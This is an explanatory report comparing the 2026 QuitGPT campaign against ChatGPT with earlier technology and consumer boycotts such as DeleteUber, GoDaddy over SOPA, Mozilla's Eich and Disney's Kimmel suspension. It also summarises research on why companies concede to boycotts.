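# QuitGPT compared with earlier consumer boycotts of technology companies

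## QuitGPT and the campaigns it is compared with

QuitGPT is a campaign that asks people to stop using ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the US company OpenAI, because of the political ties of the company and its leaders. A group of activists began it in early February 2026, the month after a public filing showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to a committee that supports President Donald Trump. Supporters cancel paid subscriptions, delete the app, switch to another chatbot and tell others to do the same. The organisers say they will stop once OpenAI's executives end their donations to Trump and to the technology industry's political committees, and the company refuses to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons.

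Customers had already boycotted other technology companies. In 2017 people deleted their Uber accounts over the company's dealings with the first Trump administration. In 2025 protesters picketed Tesla showrooms over Elon Musk's role in the second Trump administration. Since Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022, users and advertisers have left it in several waves. These campaigns differ considerably in how many customers they persuaded and in what the companies did afterwards, and people disagree about whether and how the two are connected.

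### Terms

A political boycott is an organised refusal to buy or use a company's product because of the political conduct of the company or its leaders. Political conduct includes donations, seats on government bodies, government contracts, lobbying and positions on laws. Customers who leave over a price rise or a worse product are not part of a political boycott, although their departures look the same in the company's figures.

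In a buycott, the reverse of a boycott, people buy from a company to reward its political conduct. A customer can take part in both, for example by dropping ChatGPT in anger at OpenAI and paying for Claude because its maker, Anthropic, turned down the Pentagon's terms.

A concession is a change in political conduct that meets at least part of what a campaign demanded, whatever caused it. An executive who quits a government council because his engineers were about to resign has made a concession, even if customers had nothing to do with it. Whether customers left, whether the company lost money and whether its political conduct changed are separate questions. A company can lose many users but hardly any revenue if the people who leave were on a free product, and it can lose revenue without changing its political conduct.

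Most of the money QuitGPT objects to went to super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The law lets an individual give only a few thousand dollars per election to a candidate's own campaign, so a donor who wants to put millions behind a politician usually gives to a super PAC. Much of the argument about QuitGPT is over whether customers should hold a company responsible for donations its executives make with their own money.

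### The filing and the launch

Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, on 12 September 2025, according to federal election filings summarised by Everything-PR, a public relations trade site. The gifts became public in January 2026, in the committee's report covering 1 July to 22 December. They made up about a quarter of the $102 million MAGA Inc. raised in that period.

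QuitGPT based on this its claim that OpenAI's executives are "Trump's biggest donors". The claim is true of one filing. QuitGPT explains further down the page on its website that the Brockmans led the list in that filing by $5 million, but that the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com gave more over the whole of 2025, $30 million in all.

The organisers described how the campaign began in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information in the public interest. They said they had expected the donation to be a huge story and were surprised that it was not. Friends they told about it said they would just switch to another chatbot. So the organisers posted about it on Instagram, where by their count the first post drew 20 million views, and they then put much of their effort into social media. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT'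 movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes them as a loose coalition of activists and digital organisers. They call themselves democracy activists, and some stay anonymous.

The organisers' website was up by 3 February, the date of an archived copy. Futurism reported that visitors could take part by leaving ChatGPT, cancelling a paid subscription or spreading the word. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported that people on Reddit and Instagram also urged one another to delete the app and pledged to drop ChatGPT Plus, the standard paid plan. A cancelled subscription costs OpenAI a monthly fee, while an Instagram post costs it nothing directly. Yet the organisers' running total of participants, which later reached the millions, combined signatures with shares on social media.

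The donation prompted the campaign, but the site already included a second political grievance at launch. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, was screening job applicants' résumés with a tool that ran on GPT-4, one of OpenAI's models. The tool is for recruitment and does not choose whom to arrest, though a reader who knew only the slogans might have thought otherwise. The campaign objected that OpenAI was helping ICE hire staff while ICE was, in the campaign's words, "killing Americans".

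Below these two, QuitGPT's early page had a long list of other complaints, several of which have little to do with party politics. The campaign faulted OpenAI for chatbot users who lose touch with reality, emotional dependence on AI companions, its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, the environmental cost of its data centres and its drift from its nonprofit origins. People could join over any one of these, which probably widened the campaign's appeal and makes their motives harder to determine.

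The organisers targeted ChatGPT, although other AI companies also court governments, partly because of the size of the donations. They also argued that ChatGPT was the biggest chatbot but vulnerable, because it was losing market share, OpenAI was spending far more than it earned, and its users were mostly young and progressive, with many unaware that alternatives existed. From the start, they also aimed to influence other companies, arguing that if they could hurt ChatGPT, the heads of those companies would think twice before drawing close to Trump.

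The same reasoning explains how the site handled Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. The organisers agreed that xAI was worse than OpenAI and told people not to use Grok, but took the matter no further on the ground that hardly anyone used it. As replacements they first recommended Confer, a chatbot they described as open-source and privacy-minded, and added that even Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini would be an improvement. A later version of the page listed Confer, Alpine and Lumo ahead of Claude and Gemini, and warned that larger companies do more to enable authoritarianism than smaller ones. These recommendations did not amount to a buycott, because the organisers offered Claude and Gemini as lesser evils and were not trying to reward Google or Anthropic for their political conduct.

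### The Pentagon deal

For most of February, QuitGPT's main complaint was about money. That changed on Friday 27 February, when talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic had wanted legal guarantees that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight, and that the administration would not give them. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours, OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

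In a post dated 28 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to deploy the company's models in the classified network of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Tom's Guide's *The 'QuitGPT' movement gains steam* (2026) reproduces the post. According to Common Dreams, Altman said the agreement had "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance" and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But in a statement that Euronews (2026) quoted, QuitGPT's organisers said Altman had "swooped in" for profit and had let the Pentagon use OpenAI's tools for "any lawful purpose", which they took to include killer robots and mass surveillance.

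The deal gave the campaign a different kind of grievance. The Brockmans' donations were private, months old and made to a committee that few people outside politics had heard of, whereas the contract was the company's own act and front-page news. Anthropic's refusal also gave the campaign a ready contrast. The contract concerned the product itself, because the same company supplied the models behind a customer's chatbot and those on the military's network. Subscribers could therefore feel involved in a way they might not over a donation by the company's president.

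On 3 March demonstrators with ties to QuitGPT gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Not everyone who protests against OpenAI comes for the reasons on a campaign's website. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that several people at one such protest were collecting signatures for a tax on billionaires. One protester, Girling, objected above all to rich men who can tell others what to do and answer to nobody. He said OpenAI's embrace of the military reminded him of Musk's takeover of Twitter, so for him, at least, the ChatGPT boycott and the departures from X were about the same thing.

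### From the campuses to the autumn

Over the following months the campaign spread to universities. A spokesperson told The New Arab that students were asking for help with petitions calling on their universities to divest from OpenAI, and likened this to the demands of the campus encampments. The organisers say one supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures for cancelling a contract worth more than a million dollars a year. If the contract is worth that much, it brings in about as much as 4,000 subscribers paying $20 a month, the price of ChatGPT Plus when the campaign began. The organisers also report student groups at Harvard, Stanford and Columbia, QuitGPT clubs set up by high-school pupils in Minnesota, and a QuitGPT rave at Berkeley. Scott Galloway, a business professor and podcaster, shifted the focus of Resist and Unsubscribe, his wider campaign against technology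 subscriptions, to ChatGPT.

In June, after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed papers that could lead to a share listing, QuitGPT issued a statement comparing the company to a "greedy optimization" algorithm, which takes the best short-term gain at each step and ignores what follows. According to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026), QuitGPT also argued that OpenAI had grown from a research organisation into a corporation with too much influence over politics and government contracts. A listing would also matter to a boycott in practice, since a listed company in the United States has to publish its revenue every quarter.

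By August the organisers were trying to influence politicians as much as customers, and people could join this kind of campaign without having a ChatGPT account. On Monday 10 August more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Gallup Building in Washington, where OpenAI has a lobbying office. QuitGPT organised the protest with the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. The students unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs that said "OpenAI bought my Senator". After two hours the police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that the two groups presented the protest as one of many actions in over 20 states that month, all calling on politicians to "Dump Big Tech".

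QuitGPT's activities in the autumn are less clear, because by then larger coalitions with broader aims were leading the protests. On 9 September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, called for a boycott of all generative AI in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), arguing that the leading laboratories were doing something dangerous and irreversible without public consent. QuitGPT's organisers, by contrast, direct people to other chatbots and say they are not an anti-AI movement. At the end of the month more than 15 organisations rallied outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco over data centres and the concentration of power. *2026 OpenAI 开发者日遭多个组织抗议* (杨, 2026), which relays a report by The Verge, names three: Bay Resistance, the Tech Workers Coalition and the Service Employees International Union. QuitGPT may have been among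 the others.

The "Freeze AI" walkout followed on 20 October, with rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco and asked for a pause in AI development so that Congress could write rules. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that had launched in August. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partner organisations, including the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race, but not QuitGPT. QuitGPT therefore does not seem to have been an official partner, though its supporters may well have walked out too and its August ally certainly took part. The walkout's demand also differed from QuitGPT's, since a freeze on development needs an act of Congress, whereas OpenAI and its executives could meet QuitGPT's terms by themselves.

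### What would end the boycott

The organisers have made one significant change to those terms. In February they had a single condition, which was that OpenAI's executives commit to "STOP all donations to Trump, Republicans, and their Big Tech SuperPAC". The heading above that sentence changed from "Stop Buying Elections" to "Stop Funding ICE and Authoritarianism" within the campaign's first weeks, but the condition stayed the same.

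After the Pentagon deal, QuitGPT's organisers demanded that OpenAI's executives commit to "stopping all donations to Trump and Big Tech SuperPACs" and that the company refuse to let anyone use its AI for "mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons". They said the campaign would continue until OpenAI had met both demands and someone had verified it.

The new version drops the word "Republicans", so an executive could now support a Republican senator's campaign without breaking the terms, which the February wording ruled out. It also covers a whole class of super PACs instead of just one. The first demand concerns what some wealthy individuals do with their own money, and the second concerns what the company signs. OpenAI could satisfy the second in full while Brockman ignored the first, or the other way round. Either would count as a concession, since a concession need meet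 only part of what a campaign asked for.

The ICE recruitment tool appears in neither version, even though it was one of the two main political grievances at launch. The advertisements, the data centres and the harm to users' mental health are also missing. OpenAI could meet every stated demand without addressing most of the website's complaints.

The demand about political donations is also much easier to verify than the one about military use. Super PACs have to name their donors, so a new donation would become public, though with a delay (the Brockmans' September donations took about four months to be disclosed). The public can't see how the military uses a model on a classified network, so outsiders would have to rely on published contract language and on insiders who are willing to talk.

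The super PAC that the February demand referred to was evidently Leading the Future, which supporters of the AI industry set up in 2025. It raised more than $125 million that year, according to Everything-PR, and backs candidates of both parties who want one national set of AI rules in place of separate state laws. The Brockmans gave it $25 million, separate from the $25 million for MAGA Inc. They had promised Leading the Future $50 million in total, but Brockman later decided not to pay the rest, according to a New York Times report cited in Yildirim (2026), *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*.

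### How OpenAI and Brockman explain the donations

OpenAI says that donations by executives such as Brockman are personal, that the company has given nothing to super PACs, and that it has no employee-funded political committee. TechRadar noted that OpenAI had made no public response to QuitGPT in the campaign's first weeks.

Brockman told WIRED that the gifts were personal and that he also meant them to serve OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. On this account, he wanted a government that would take AI seriously and help it along, and he gave the money to support politicians he thought were doing so, not as a favour to a party.

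If the Brockmans' donations are private, a customer who punishes OpenAI for them is punishing the wrong party, along with several thousand employees who had no say. But a president who gives to further the company's mission is doing with his own money something close to what a company's lobbyists do with its money, and it is hard to then ask customers to see no connection. QuitGPT ignores the distinction. Its site says that OpenAI gave Trump 26 times as much as any other major AI company. The figure seems to add the Brockmans' $25 million to the $1 million that Altman gave to Trump's inaugural fund, and so to count two executives' personal giving as the company's. Reasonable people can disagree about whether it should matter to a subscriber that the money came from OpenAI's leaders rather than the company, and the same question comes up with every technology company whose leader is also a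 political figure.

### The earlier campaigns

It came up in the campaign against Uber, which objected partly to the chief executive accepting a seat on a presidential advisory council, and even more in the campaigns against Tesla and X, which objected to Musk. In all four cases, the campaigners targeted a company to put pressure on a person.

Only some of the campaigns offered to stop if their target met certain terms. QuitGPT has put its terms in writing. DeleteUber spread as a hashtag without a formal organisation or list of demands, but the obvious remedy was for Uber's chief executive to leave the council. The organisers of the Tesla Takedown protests mostly wanted to shrink Musk's fortune and with it his influence, and did not promise to stop if he took a particular step. The departures from X fit the definition of a political boycott least well. Many people left individually, some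 for political reasons and some because they found the site had become unpleasant, and the organised part was mainly a campaign by civil-rights groups aimed at advertisers.

The boycotts also differed in what participants gave up. Deleting Uber's app took a few minutes, and Lyft offered the same ride in most American cities. Leaving ChatGPT is about as quick, though a heavy user loses saved conversations and habits. A Tesla owner who sold in protest gave up a car worth tens of thousands of dollars, while a prospective buyer could choose another make. People who left X lost their audience, which they could not take to another site.

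| Campaign | Date | Grievance | Demand | What campaigners asked customers to give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuitGPT | From early February 2026 | The Brockmans' $25 million to MAGA Inc.; ICE's recruitment tool; from 27–28 February, the Pentagon deal | Executives stop all donations to Trump and to technology-industry super PACs; OpenAI refuses mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons | ChatGPT, above all paid subscriptions |
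| DeleteUber | From late January 2017 | Uber's conduct during a New York taxi drivers' stoppage against Trump's travel ban; chief executive Travis Kalanick's seat on Trump's economic advisory council | No formal list; in practice, that Kalanick leave the council | An Uber account and the app |
| Tesla protests | From February 2025 | Musk's spending on Trump's 2024 election and his part in cutting federal agencies | No fixed terms; the aim was to reduce Musk's wealth and political influence | Tesla cars, plans to buy one, and Tesla shares |
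| Departures from X | From October 2022, with a new wave after the November 2024 election | Musk's loosening of content moderation and, later, his support for Trump | None common to all; civil-rights groups wanted Musk to keep up moderation | For users, an account and its followers; for advertisers, space on the site |

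## The view that a narrow, easy boycott can move a company

In *Raving Against the Machine*, QuitGPT's organisers explain why they expect their campaign to work by quoting the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman's view that "the most effective consumer boycotts are narrow, and they are easy". They say QuitGPT fits this description perfectly.

Bregman (2026) argues in *Quit ChatGPT*, an essay dated 4 March, that a boycott should pick one target, as the Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, did in 1955 when they boycotted the city's buses instead of taking on all of segregation at once. It should also ask little of each person, and a subscriber can cancel ChatGPT in ten seconds. People need an alternative too, and he thinks the other chatbots are at least as good as ChatGPT. In his account, #DeleteFacebook failed because people who left lost their photos, contacts and groups, and boycotts of Amazon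 fail because many Americans can hardly shop without it. He contrasts these with the boycott of Nestlé that began in 1977 over its marketing of infant formula, and the 2023 boycott of Bud Light, which American conservatives started after the brand worked with a transgender influencer. Those boycotts asked people to buy a different coffee or beer, which he calls "something anyone could do on a Tuesday afternoon".

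The rest of Bregman's argument is about OpenAI's finances. He writes that the company was on track to lose $14 billion in 2026, that its market share had fallen from 69% to 45% in a year, and that it had started running advertisements, which Altman once called a last resort. Investors in such a company watch its subscriber numbers closely, so he expects them to notice every cancellation. If OpenAI suffers, its competitors should heed the warning, as QuitGPT's organisers also hope.

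Most of Bregman's argument explains why customers would leave and why losing them would hurt OpenAI. He says much less about why OpenAI would respond by changing its political conduct. A company short of money might instead sell more advertising or seek more government contracts, which is the opposite of what he wants. He also calls the Nestlé and Bud Light boycotts successful without saying whether he means that sales fell or that the companies did what the boycotters asked.

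### Galloway's case for cancelling subscriptions

*Resist and Unsubscribe* (Galloway, 2026) called on 30 January for a monthlong "economic strike" against technology companies, after immigration agents shot dead a nurse, Alex Pretti, in Minnesota. Scott Galloway mainly wanted to influence President Trump, who he argued responds to markets rather than protests. Trump had paused most of his new tariffs in April 2025 after turmoil in the bond market, and in January 2026 he backed away from threats against European countries over Greenland after markets fell. Seven technology companies make up more than a third of the S&P 500 share index. Galloway reasoned that if customers slowed those companies' growth even slightly, their shares would fall and their chief executives would have a reason to stand up to Trump.

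Galloway chose subscriptions because investors in technology companies pay for growth. He wrote that losing 2% of revenue would matter to OpenAI but not to L'Oréal. In *The Algebra of Resistance*, Galloway (2026) used this reasoning to work out what one subscriber is worth. ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month brings in $240 a year. OpenAI was about to raise money at a valuation of about $850 billion, some 42 times its yearly revenue of $20 billion, so at the same ratio one cancellation takes about $10,000 off the company's value. Cancelling saves the subscriber money and carries no risk, whereas a worker who goes on strike can lose a job.

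That ratio is an average, and investors don't apply it customer by customer. They revalue a company when its growth falls short of their expectations. One of Galloway's examples is the phone company T-Mobile, which added 30,000 fewer subscribers in a quarter than analysts had forecast and lost $12 billion of market value in after-hours trading. That is $400,000 for each missing subscriber, far more than any of them would ever have paid, so investors must have been reacting to what the shortfall implied about future growth. Cancellations could lower OpenAI's valuation in the same way if its investors noticed them and expected more to follow.

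*Your spend as a ‘weapon’* (Stoller, 2026) explains that Galloway estimated cancellations from visits to his website rather than counting them. He assumed that 5% of visitors each cancelled two subscriptions, worth a combined $30 a month. On the 1.5 million visits he had reported by 20 February, that comes to $27 million a year in lost sales. He values companies in the industry at ten times sales, so the loss in market value would be about $270 million, close to the quarter of a billion he claimed. QuitGPT's organisers seem to have done similar arithmetic. They credit their boycott with 200,000 cancellations and a $1.5 billion fall in OpenAI's value, or $7,500 per cancellation. No outsider has confirmed either total.

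Galloway's campaign was also much less narrow than Bregman would advise. It named ten companies, including Amazon, and eight more that Galloway said enabled ICE, and at the start it asked people to cancel Claude as well as ChatGPT. He told Stoller that most economic strikes fail, and that his own had come up in product meetings and the cafeteria at the companies he named, but not yet in their boardrooms. He thinks a few have worked, though, including the 2025 boycott of Disney over Jimmy Kimmel. That case and two older ones, GoDaddy and Mozilla, are probably the best precedents for this view.

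### GoDaddy and the SOPA bill, December 2011

GoDaddy, the largest registrar of internet domain names, supported the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a copyright bill in the US Congress that would have made internet companies block access to sites accused of piracy. On Thursday 22 December 2011, a Reddit user called on people to move their domains to other registrars on 29 December. That evening, GoDaddy said it had seen no impact on its business. By early Friday afternoon, about a day after the first call, it had withdrawn its support for the bill.

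Very few customers had left GoDaddy by the time it gave in. Berkens (2011), in *2 Days Loss From Transfers Out Of Godaddy.com*, reported that about 15,000 domains moved away on the Thursday and 21,000 on the Friday. But GoDaddy had been losing 13,000 to 15,000 a day before anyone mentioned a boycott, according to Techdirt's *GoDaddy Says It Doesn't Support PIPA Either, As Domains Keep Transferring Away* (2011). Friday's losses were therefore 6,000 to 8,000 higher than usual, out of more than 50 million domains, and some of those transfers came after the company had given in.

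More domains moved to GoDaddy than left it on 29 December, the day campaigners had chosen for the boycott. Techdirt's *GoDaddy Boycott Fizzles; Twice As Many Domains Transfer In As Out* (2011) reported that 14,492 left and 27,843 arrived. These daily figures track which servers a domain points to, which is only a rough guide to who has changed registrar, and one rival, Namecheap, said it had gained far more domains than GoDaddy was reported to have lost. Berkens (2012), in *2 Weeks Of SOPA*, later obtained counts of completed transfers, which showed that 100,000 domains left GoDaddy and 117,000 joined over two weeks. Without a figure for a normal fortnight, it is hard to say how many of the 100,000 left because of the boycott. GoDaddy was also advertising heavily at the time, which may have brought in some of the newcomers. Its chief executive, Warren Adelman, did admit to The Next Web that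 transfers were running above normal rates because of SOPA.

Some of the pressure came from unusually prominent customers. Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, said he would move its domains away from GoDaddy. Ben Huh, who ran the Cheezburger network of humour sites, threatened to move 1,000 domains and urged Google to reconsider its business with GoDaddy. eWeek reports that GoDaddy announced its reversal on Twitter in a reply to Huh. Rivals meanwhile offered discount codes to anyone who switched.

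The concession also required very little of GoDaddy. The company gave up no product or contract, and in its press release it left itself room to support the bill again "when and if the Internet community supports it". On the 29th it went further and said it opposed SOPA. Techdirt credited the episode with helping to get other companies to back away from the bill. That is some evidence for Bregman's idea that one boycott can warn other companies, although many of them were under pressure over SOPA anyway.

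### Mozilla and Brendan Eich, spring 2014

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made its co-founder Brendan Eich chief executive on 24 March 2014. Eich had given $1,000 in 2008 to the campaign for Proposition 8, a ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California. The Los Angeles Times had reported the gift in 2012, and critics brought it up again the day after his appointment. He resigned on 3 April.

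Several other organisations were involved during those nine days, which Mozilla's *FAQ on CEO Resignation* (2014) sets out in order. Rarebit, a small software developer, was the first to declare a boycott and pulled its app from Firefox's store. CREDO, a mobile phone company that supports activism, launched a petition on 30 March. On 31 March, the dating site OkCupid urged visitors using Firefox to open the site in another browser. Nonprofit Quarterly (2014) found it unusual that another business had organised so much of the pressure.

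The number of people who stopped using Firefox is unknown. CREDO's petition passed 70,800 signatures, according to eWeek's *Mozilla's CEO Choice Stirs Up Resistance From Employees, Firefox Users*, but Mozilla had over half a billion users, and people could sign without switching browsers. Firefox was free, so those who switched had no payment to cancel. Staff played a smaller part than the headlines suggested. Mozilla says that fewer than ten employees publicly asked Eich to go, that none of them reported to him, and that the board offered him another senior post, which he declined. Mozilla had an interest in showing that it had not forced him out, but it also says that intense pressure from the press and social media made his job impossible. Eich said he could not be an effective leader under the circumstances.

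The Mozilla case is the closest precedent for the part of QuitGPT that concerns Brockman, because in both cases the money was an executive's own. Mozilla came under pressure even though nobody had accused it of funding Proposition 8. The cases differ in that Eich's gift was six years old, the Brockmans' was 25,000 times larger, and Mozilla depended on volunteers and goodwill far more than OpenAI does. CREDO's petition demanded that Eich declare his support for same-sex marriage or leave. His resignation met that demand and so counts as a concession, but he did not renounce the donation, and a campaign that wants an executive to stop giving would have gained little from his departure.

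Losing a founder was a bigger sacrifice for Mozilla than GoDaddy had made, and it didn't end the dispute. The National Organization for Marriage, which had backed the ban on same-sex marriage, responded by asking its supporters to remove Firefox from their computers, as WHYY's *Anti-gay marriage group calls for Firefox boycott* reports. OpenAI could face a similar response if its executives publicly broke with Trump.

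### Disney and Jimmy Kimmel, September 2025

The Disney boycott is closer to QuitGPT in another way, because people took part by cancelling subscriptions. On 15 September 2025 Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night host on Disney's ABC network, accused conservatives of trying to score political points from the killing of Charlie Kirk, a Republican activist. Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, suggested that Disney could lose its licences. ABC suspended the show on the 17th. Viewers began cancelling Disney+ and Hulu, Disney's streaming services, and by the 20th Fortune (2025) had reported that actors from Disney's Marvel productions were telling them to. On the 22nd Disney announced that Kimmel would return the next day.

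The research firm Antenna estimates how many people cancel streaming services from receipts and from card and bank data. Its monthly churn rate divides the cancellations in a month by the number of subscribers at the end of the month before. TheWrap's *Disney+ and Hulu Cancellation Rates Doubled Amid Jimmy Kimmel Suspension Saga* published these estimates for the United States:

| Service | Churn, August 2025 | Churn, September 2025 | Cancellations in September (average of the previous three months) | Sign-ups in September |
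|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disney+ | 4% | 8% | 3.0 million (1.2 million) | 2.18 million |
| Hulu | 5% | 10% | 4.1 million (1.9 million) | 2.1 million |
| HBO Max | 7% | 9% | – | 1.86 million |
| Apple TV+ | 6% | 7% | – | 1.98 million |
| Netflix | 2% | 2% | – | 1.6 million |

Antenna declined to attribute the whole rise to Kimmel. Disney was also telling subscribers about a coming price increase, and StreamTV Insider's *Did the Kimmel kerfuffle cause Disney+, Hulu churn to double?* points out that cancellations rose at most of the big services that month, perhaps because football fans were rearranging their subscriptions. HBO Max had neither a boycott nor a price increase, and its cancellation rate rose by two percentage points. If the rates at Disney+ and Hulu would have risen by two points anyway, the boycott and the price notices together account for the other two points at Disney+ and three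 at Hulu. That is still very roughly two million cancellations, with people who dropped both services counted twice. Some of those subscribers came back, and an insider told TheWrap that the cancellations subsided quickly. The monthly figures also don't show how many people had cancelled by the 22nd, when Disney made its decision.

Many other people were pressing Disney by then. More than 475 performers and writers signed an open letter that ACLU (2025) published hours before the announcement, Hollywood unions held a rally the same day, and the company's former chief executive Michael Eisner had condemned the suspension. Even two Republican senators criticized Carr. Kimmel was also negotiating directly with Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger. Two insiders told TheWrap (*Inside Disney's Kimmel Decision*) that neither the boycott nor the letter had influenced the decision. Their denial is weak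 evidence, since companies have good reason to deny giving in to a boycott. But performers and customers were protesting during the same five days, so their effects can't be separated.

Putting the show back on air was simple, but it was politically the riskiest of the three concessions. Carr had made his threat less than a week earlier, and Trump had celebrated the suspension. Sinclair and Nexstar, which own local stations that reach about 23% of ABC's audience, kept refusing to broadcast the show until 26 September, when they backed down after winning little from Disney, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sinclair, Nexstar Bring Back ABC’s Jimmy Kimmel Show Tonight* (2025). So a company can give its critics what they want even when the administration opposes it, as OpenAI's executives would also have to do.

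The three cases support some parts of Bregman's argument better than others. Customers had close substitutes each time, and each company gave way within ten days, much as Uber did in 2017. But GoDaddy was growing and Disney was profitable, so neither case tests his claim that a company losing money is easier to move. Each company could also end the dispute with a single announcement, whereas QuitGPT's demands would bind OpenAI and its executives permanently. The campaign was still organising protests six months after it began. People remember these three boycotts partly because they succeeded, so they don't show how often a narrow, easy boycott fails.

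### The Montgomery comparison

Bregman calls OpenAI "our bus company". He says the Montgomery boycott lasted 381 days, broke the bus company financially and broke segregated transit across the American South. Galloway puts the loss at about $3,000 a day, or $1.1 million over the whole boycott. He also mentions, as Bregman does not, that segregation on the buses ended in 1956 after the Supreme Court declared it unconstitutional. City and state law required segregated seating, so the company could not simply have abolished it to win its passengers back. The boycott may well have helped by keeping attention on the buses for over a year, but that is different from a company changing its conduct to protect its revenue.

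QuitGPT resembles the Montgomery bus boycott in choosing a single target, but the Montgomery boycott was not easy. People walked to work or relied on a pool of 300 private cars for more than a year, which conflicts with Bregman's claim that great boycotts do not need heroic activists. QuitGPT's task is easier in one respect, because OpenAI and its executives can meet its demands without a court ruling.

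## The view that publicity, staff and politicians matter more than lost sales

GoDaddy dropped its support for SOPA about a day after the first call for a boycott, when hardly any of its customers had moved. That fits the view of sociologists who study how activists influence companies, who see a boycott mainly as a threat to a company's reputation. They argue that departing customers help by giving reporters something to write about, but that executives usually give in because the publicity worries people they depend on, such as staff, investors, business partners and politicians.

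Some campaigners share this view. In the 1980s the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, called for a boycott of Heinz because the fleets that caught tuna for its StarKist brand were killing dolphins. McDonnell and King (2013) recount in *Keeping up Appearances* that the group's executive director did not pretend the boycott would noticeably reduce Heinz's revenue. The group wanted people to associate Heinz, which marketed itself as caring and health-conscious, with the slaughter of dolphins.

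### Which companies concede

The main evidence comes from Brayden King, who teaches management at Northwestern University. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), he studied why some companies give in to boycotts and others don't, using boycotts of large listed companies that five national newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005. According to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of the 144 companies (37%) conceded. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got a lot of coverage, and coverage had a larger effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined. King concluded that boycotts owe their influence above all to "their ability to damage corporate reputations".

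King (2008) also found that companies were more likely to concede if their sales had already been falling. The boycotts hadn't caused those declines, but a company in trouble probably finds bad press harder to withstand. This gives some support to Bregman's claim that OpenAI's weak position makes it easier to influence, although Bregman was writing about losses and market share rather than sales.

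Other counts of how often boycotts work are lower. The Kellogg School of Management, where King works, puts the rate at about 25% for 133 boycotts of 177 companies. *Blacklisted Benefactors* (McDonnell and Werner, 2015) found 23% in a similar set and gives 28% for King's 2008 study. These rates cover only boycotts reported in national newspapers, and most boycotts probably never are. McDonnell and King argue that companies are unlikely to respond to a boycott that no newspaper has covered. If so, the success rate for all boycotts is well below a quarter, and coverage matters even more than the studies suggest.

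It is harder to show that coverage causes concessions. Reporters may write more about a boycott because it is already causing trouble inside the company, or because they expect it to succeed. Boycotts with more coverage would then win concessions more often even if the articles changed nobody's mind.

These researchers also use a stricter definition of a concession than this report's. They count one only when a company publicly acknowledges the boycotters' demands and says it will comply. GoDaddy's response qualifies. Mozilla's is doubtful because the company presented Eich's resignation as his own choice. An executive who quietly stopped donating would not appear in their data.

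### How investors react

King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, compared two kinds of damage to the 177 companies: the fall in share price when activists announced the boycott, and the number of newspaper articles that followed.

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to boycotts, so King used the abnormal return, which for each day is R − (a + bM). R is the return on the company's shares, M is the return on the whole market, and a and b describe how the shares had moved with the market beforehand. He added up the abnormal returns for the days around the announcement. On average, the shares ended up about half a percent below where they would otherwise have been.

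That first fall in share price was larger for big companies and smaller for companies with plenty of cash or a high place in *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired companies. Demonstrations, celebrity support and the size of the group behind the boycott made no detectable difference.

Campaigners had much more influence over the coverage. Boycotts run by large organisations got more than ten times as many follow-up articles as those run by informal groups, and celebrity support almost quadrupled coverage. Coverage then affected the share price, with each earlier article deepening investors' reaction to the next day of reporting by about 0.6 percentage points. A boycott therefore did most of its damage by staying in the news. QuitGPT began as a loose coalition, the kind of group that newspapers in the 1990s tended to stop covering after a day, but it could reach people directly through Instagram.

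King and another sociologist, Sarah Soule, had earlier studied 342 protests of all kinds against listed companies, which The New York Times had reported between 1962 and 1990. Over the 26 trading days around a protest, the company's shares fell about 1% more than expected. The fall shrank to 0.4% when they left out protests that coincided with other major company news, such as an acquisition or an earnings announcement. Falls were larger when the newspaper's article was longer, but the number of protesters made no clear difference, and investors reacted no worse to protests that came with a boycott.

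Investors reacted most strongly to protests about the treatment of workers or consumers, which lowered returns by a further four to six percentage points. They may have worried about strikes, or about customers who disliked the product itself. QuitGPT's complaints about harm to users' mental health concern the treatment of consumers, but its formal demands do not. Investors in the 1970s and 1980s would probably have paid less attention to an objection to political donations by OpenAI's president.

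### Good works and press releases

A worried company can respond without conceding. McDonnell and King paired each of 221 companies that activists had boycotted between 1990 and 2005 with a company of similar size and reputation that nobody was boycotting. They counted press releases about good works, such as disaster relief, scholarships or support for the arts, in the six months before and after each boycott began.

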